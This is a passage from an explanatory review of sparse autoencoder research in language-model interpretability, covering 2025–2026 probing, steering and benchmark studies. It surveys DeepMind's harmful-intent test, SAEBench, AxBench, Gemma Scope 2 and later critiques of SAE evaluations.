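Sam Marks, who had earlier used SAEs to remove unwanted cues from a classifier, raised a different objection in an exchange that he copied into the comments. Neel Nanda, of the DeepMind team, had argued that a complete and clean decomposition into concepts should have done better at OOD probing. Marks replied that even a perfect SAE might not give sparse probes that generalise much better than linear ones. In his view, the experiment tested a claim about classifiers, that they generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and the failure of that claim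 counts against interpretability in general more than against SAEs. He thought a fairer test would let people choose which latents a classifier may use, based on their understanding of those latents.

Nanda answered that people need to detect harmful intent, so SAEs should be useful for it if they are justified on practical grounds. He would have been content with a result slightly below the linear probe's, but he took the large gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

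Marks's argument weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from the sparse probes, but it doesn't explain the reconstruction result, where the probe wasn't restricted to a few concepts. Linear probes did worse on these SAEs' reconstructions than on the original activations, which wouldn't have happened if the decomposition had missed nothing.

### What the team concluded

The probing test used only JumpReLU SAEs, either from Gemma Scope or newly trained on chat data. It compared SAE probes with linear probes, not with probes on other SAE designs. Smith and colleagues also trained Gated and TopK SAEs on the same layer to study high-frequency latents, but they reported no probing results for them. The test therefore cannot show whether JumpReLU's better reconstruction made its latents more useful than those of other designs.

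The team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment" and would keep SAEs as one tool among others. It called the probing results disheartening but said they were not enough to justify the change alone. Other groups had reported similar disappointments with probing, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model), and the successes so far seemed mostly to involve niche or artificial tasks. Nanda said that team members disagreed about how much weight to give the probing test.

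Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour in models, and said they might return to SAE research if there was progress on its main problems. But they doubted that SAEs would transform interpretability and suspected that the field had invested too much in them. They advised researchers to spend much less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, where they had claimed a lead for their own JumpReLU design, and more on finding out why SAEs fell short on downstream tasks.

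The team's work moved in that practical direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues described a year-long shift away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models, towards safety problems where they could measure progress with test tasks. The team's later posts, listed in *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, cover subjects such as comparing models and the effects of fine-tuning on safety, and none has a title about SAE methods. Even so, McDougall and colleagues released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025.

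## Wider tests and Gemma Scope 2, 2025 to 2026

DeepMind's harmful-intent test covered a single concept. Kantamneni and colleagues, including Rajamanoharan and Nanda, had posted a much broader comparison a month earlier. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a headline ran on a front page, and whether one sentence follows from another.

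### Probing under difficult conditions

The probes used the activation of each prompt's last token at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probes used Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents, and the team trained each probe on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. The team chose the least sparse version of each SAE because probes on sparser versions did worse.

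The team measured how much SAE probes add to five ordinary methods, including logistic regression (a standard way to train a linear probe). For each dataset, it picked the method with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded that method's AUROC on test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. This prevents researchers from trying many SAEs and reporting whichever happens to do best on the test set. It also means an extra option can lower the final score if it looks better in validation than it really is.

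That happened with plentiful, balanced data, where the team had expected little from SAEs. The procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The team hoped SAEs would help in four harder conditions, where a probe built from meaningful concepts might need less evidence.

| Condition | What the team varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
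| Unbalanced classes | Positive examples from 5% to 95% of the data | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped at random | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
| Shifted test data | Eight datasets with changes such as translation into another language | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

A single latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. It was closer to a latent for an English expression than to one for a concept. Removing irrelevant latents from the probes recovered only a little of the performance lost on shifted data, so accidental cues were probably not the main problem.

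Some early results did favour SAEs. But Anthropic's study of biology-related misuse had compared its SAE probes with a weak baseline, built from each activation coordinate's highest value across the prompt. In Kantamneni and colleagues' own tests, SAE probes restricted to the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's highest value across the prompt, as the Anthropic study had, raised this to 19.6%. The team then trained a better whole-prompt baseline, with the score

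Σ_t a_t (v·x_t)

where x_t is the activation at token t, v is a learned direction that scores each token, and the weights a_t come from a second learned direction that picks out the tokens that matter. With this baseline available, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

A latent that separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing turned out to respond to full stops, which ended the ChatGPT texts more often than the human ones. The team also found the same fault in the dataset with logistic regression, by running it over ordinary text and looking at which tokens scored highest.

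One SAE result held up in part. In CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a single latent matched the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did. But the two had about the same accuracy overall, so the latent must have done worse on the other sentences.

### Steering and concept detection

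Researchers also hoped to use latents for steering, or changing a model's output by altering its activations while it runs. The simplest way is to add a multiple of a latent's direction d_i to the activation at each token. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared this with other methods in *AxBench*, using 500 concepts for each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took the concepts from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept had a latent that was supposed to match it.

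A language model gave each steered response three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any of the three gives 0.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
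|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between the average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
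| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

Much of the SAEs' poor detection score came from choosing latents by their descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used 144 labelled examples to choose the latent instead, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. This only matched a classifier that counts words, and the simple difference between averages did better with the same examples. Choosing latents this way did not improve steering. The linear probe, one of the best detectors, steered worse than the SAEs, so a direction that detects a concept well does not necessarily steer well.

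Results on unlearning were no better. *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) found that suppressing latents related to bioweapons removed knowledge of the subject less effectively than existing methods.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the AxBench result was too harsh on SAEs. They matched Gemma Scope latents to the tags on posts in Stack Exchange's question-and-answer forums and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. This shows that some latents steer fairly well but had been missed because their descriptions were poor. It is weaker evidence that SAEs can match fine-tuning, because LoRA was tested on different concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than it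 had in AxBench, which suggests that they were easier. And the concept a user needs may not be among the best matches.

### Did better reconstruction bring better scores?

These comparisons are between SAEs and other methods, so they don't show whether JumpReLU's reconstruction gains were useful. To compare SAE designs with one another, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, at matched sizes and a wide range of L0, and scored them on eight measures. Their main results concern SAEs with about 65,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

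When L0 was below 100, BatchTopK had the best reconstruction, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-anneal (an improved ReLU design), and plain ReLU. At L0 between 100 and 500, the first five were about level. TopK's lead over JumpReLU reverses the July 2024 result, but Karvonen and colleagues also used their own training code, a smaller model, and 500 million training tokens instead of 8 billion. Since the order of the two changed between set-ups, the difference in reconstruction is too small to be a good reason for choosing one over the other.

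The Matryoshka SAE is the clearest example of how reconstruction quality can fail to predict usefulness. It addresses a flaw called feature absorption, which the sparsity penalty encourages. Suppose an SAE has one latent for mammals and another for pigs. Both should be active on the word "pig", but the SAE can use one fewer latent by adding the mammal direction to the pig latent and leaving the mammal latent off. This lowers L0 without hurting reconstruction, but the mammal latent now means "mammals except pigs", so anyone using it to detect mammals will miss some without knowing which.

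A Matryoshka SAE puts its latents in order and requires several nested groups, such as the first 2,000, the first 8,000 and the full set, to reconstruct the activation alone:

L(x) = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖² + sparsity term

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents. If the mammal latent is in the smallest group and the pig latent is not, the small group can represent a pig only by activating the mammal latent. General concepts therefore keep their own latents, but the reconstruction from the full set is slightly worse.

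At an L0 of 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores on five of the eight measures. These included absorption, probing with a single latent, and RAVEL, which tests whether changing latents can make a model's output place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language Parisians speak. The Matryoshka SAEs in this comparison used BatchTopK to select latents, so they differed from the BatchTopK SAEs mainly in the loss. This change worsened reconstruction but improved most of the concept scores.

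Large differences in reconstruction were somewhat more informative. Plain ReLU SAEs reconstructed worst and also scored below every other design on four of the concept measures. But ReLU SAEs with more than 200 active latents did best at single-latent probing. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their own probes on eight designs and found a slight but statistically insignificant improvement in the newer ones.

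### What changed in Gemma Scope 2

DeepMind's second release, in December 2025, covers every layer of ten Gemma 3 models, in base and chat versions ranging from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues say they kept JumpReLU SAEs because these reconstruct slightly better, a lead the SAEBench ranking had put in doubt, and because they could easily add terms to the loss. Most of the changes address flaws found since 2024.

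| Change | Earlier flaw |
|---|---|
| The July 2024 penalty that aims for a chosen L0 | Researchers had to find the right λ by trial and error |
| A second penalty on latents that are active too often | High-frequency latents |
| A version of the Matryoshka loss | Feature absorption |
| Fine-tuning on real user prompts and the chat model's own responses | The first chat SAEs had seen only ordinary documents in chat format |

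An aggressive version of the frequency penalty eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. The chat fine-tuning resembles the step that had helped in the harmful-intent test. But McDougall and colleagues evaluated only reconstruction, firing rates, automated interpretability and how well the SAEs could be used to trace computations. They reported no probing or steering scores, so it is unknown whether the new SAEs would do better on the harmful-intent test, where earlier results had disappointed the team.

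Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that basic SAE research is a low priority for the team, which hopes other researchers will find the tools useful. McDougall and colleagues were encouraged by what outsiders had done with the first release and by a surge of work that uses SAEs to trace multi-step computations. To support such tracing, the release also includes transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. The team wanted to see the tools applied to problems such as strange model behaviour and was less interested in new SAE designs. Its list of open problems again includes finding downstream tasks on which to compare SAEs with simple baselines.

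### Recovering known features, and random baselines

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so researchers cannot directly check whether an SAE has found them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so a perfect solution was possible.

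When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs all explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, and nearly all of those were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, reconstruction was again similar across the four designs, but TopK found 99.9% of the features and the other three found almost none.

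Uneven feature frequencies explain how an SAE can reconstruct data well but recover the true features poorly. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences. An SAE can therefore rebuild much of the data from a few hundred correct directions and approximate the rest with mixtures.

This is a poor result for JumpReLU, because TopK recovered about five times as many features, even though JumpReLU had narrowly beaten it on reconstruction. However, the simulation suits TopK because the number of active features stays fairly close to 20 on every sample, and real text may vary more.

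In the second part of the study, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, with one part of each SAE fixed at random values. They reasoned that these SAEs should do much worse than normal ones if the standard scores reflect what an SAE has learned. The best of them came close to normal SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), single-latent probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72).

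The baseline behind the closest results was only partly random and could still learn a good deal. Training could move each latent's direction as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction that meets this condition can still have a similarity of 0.6 to something it has learned, whereas two random directions in Gemma 2 2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

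SAEs with completely fixed directions are a stricter test. Fixing the directions cut the explained variance from 0.85 to 0.58 for JumpReLU at an L0 of 160, and lowered the RAVEL score from about 0.73 to about 0.6 for BatchTopK. So training the directions does improve these measures. In single-latent probing, however, the scores for trained and fixed directions differed by at most 0.07. Among tens of thousands of latents, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

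### Can the benchmark scores be trusted?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), David Chanin, who had worked on SAEBench, tested six of its measures for random noise, improvement as an SAE trains, and agreement with known features. The last test used 35 SAEs trained on artificial activations with 16,384 true features, some arranged in hierarchies. Its main yardstick was the average similarity in direction between latents and the true features they were paired with.

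This last test could cover only three types of measure, because RAVEL and automated interpretability need real language. Sparse probing did reasonably well, and its rank correlation with true quality was 0.48 to 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement) on tasks that combined several features. It was worse at distinguishing strong SAEs from each other, because nearly all of them scored above 99% on the easier tasks.

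The other two measures failed. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the latents tied to one category, such as a profession, and checks that only the classifier for that category becomes less accurate. At its standard setting, its correlation with true quality was −0.03. Spurious correlation removal takes a classifier that mixes up two concepts, such as profession and gender, and checks whether deleting the gender latents makes it better at predicting profession. A perfect SAE, built from the true features, scored lower on this measure than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents deleted, the measure's correlation with true quality was −0.64. On real activations, scores on both measures fell as training went on.

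These were two of the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs had won. The case for them now rests on RAVEL, probing, and absorption, the last of which Chanin did not audit. Small differences between designs are also hard to detect. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Reconstruction appeals to researchers partly because they can measure it precisely.

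The audit casts much less doubt on the comparisons between SAEs and other methods, because those tested concept detection or steering as goals in themselves, not as proxies for some underlying quality of the SAE.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) make the best case for SAEs in *Position*, and they accept most of the negative results. They point out that probing, steering and unlearning all begin with a concept the researcher has already named, so researchers can use labelled examples, prompts and fine-tuning instead. SAEs should be more useful when the researcher is trying to discover the concept, because they supply a long but manageable list of candidates that nobody has to guess in advance.

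One of their two main examples is a study led by Movva of what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, picked the latents that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or directly prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful.

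In the other example, Anthropic researchers used a close relative of SAEs to study how a model writes a rhyming couplet. When the first line ended in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line. Experiments that altered the activations confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme.

Peng and colleagues add that unreliable latents can still be useful for discovery. If a latent leads researchers to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, they can label the headlines directly and test the idea without the SAE. The latent can serve this purpose even if it misses a tenth of the protest headlines, though the same gap would make it a worse detector.

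Peng and colleagues' argument for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts fits the evidence well, but it has been tested less rigorously than claims that SAEs are useful for known concepts. When Kantamneni and colleagues searched for faults in datasets, which was also a search for unknown concepts, logistic regression gave results similar to those from SAEs. They still granted SAEs one advantage in principle, because an SAE can separate several patterns while a single classifier points to one broad pattern. Peng and colleagues do not rule out success with known concepts, and they acknowledge that some researchers consider tasks like steering more important than discovery.

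In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire raised a more basic challenge. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* argued that researchers can study a model's ordinary neurons without a learned dictionary. Its evidence was that short descriptions of neurons in a Qwen model predicted with 95% accuracy whether those neurons would fire on a passage.
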